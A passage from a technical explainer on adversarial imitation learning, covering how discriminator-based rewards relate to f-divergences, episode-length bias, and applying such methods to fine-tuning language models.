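Then f(1) = 0, u f′(u) − f(u) = r(u), and f″(u) = r′(u)/u. If r increases with u, f″ is positive and f is convex. DAIL's reward meets this condition and therefore belongs to an f-divergence, at least for episodes of fixed length. FAIRL's reward does not, because it falls as u rises above 0.37. That may help to explain its poor results in both the 2021 and 2025 comparisons.

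Deriving a reward from an f-divergence thus constrains it very little. The reward must increase with the density ratio, but the derivation does not determine how quickly it should rise, whether it should have an upper limit or how large it should be for bad behaviour. If the learner can represent the expert, all these rewards lead to the same solution when the problem is solved exactly. Their differences affect how training proceeds, which the derivation does not describe.

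The derivation also doesn't cover the arcade games, because their episodes vary in length. Forcing a fixed length made performance much worse. AIRL and the negative variant did badly on these games, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end episodes early. DAIL and GAIL both have positive rewards, so the sign of the reward alone cannot explain the difference between them.

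### Discriminators for language models

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. The dynamics are known and deterministic, so the learner need not explore to learn what an action does. It can also restart from any point in a recorded response. The algorithm of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues requires such restarts, which are rarely possible with a physical robot.

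Because the transitions are deterministic, the earlier equivalence between the entropy-regularized game and maximum likelihood holds exactly on a finite dataset if the learner generates its responses from the recorded prompts.

Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this connection to derive a fine-tuning objective from IQ-Learn. The objective is maximum likelihood plus a penalty on inconsistent values at successive tokens. They reported that it preserved more variety in the generated text while maintaining task performance.

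Even with known dynamics, a matching learner cannot infer a missing action from where it leads, as it can in the problems with bad absorbing states. Each state contains its whole history, so a response that departs from a recorded one can never rejoin it. A tabular matching learner would have no information about how to respond to a new prompt, so performance in practice depends entirely on how the networks generalise. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, so a flexible discriminator can memorise the recorded ones.

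Episode length can cause the same bias in language models as in robotics, because the model's own output determines when a response ends. If the reward is −log D per token and the discriminator outputs D = 0.5 throughout, a 200-token response receives a total reward of about 139 and a 100-token response about 69. Scoring each completed response once removes this automatic bonus for length, but the learning algorithm must then attribute that score to individual tokens.

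Optimisation also remains difficult. A small model may be unable to reproduce a larger model's text, in which case the computational barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues found for misspecified next-token training can apply.
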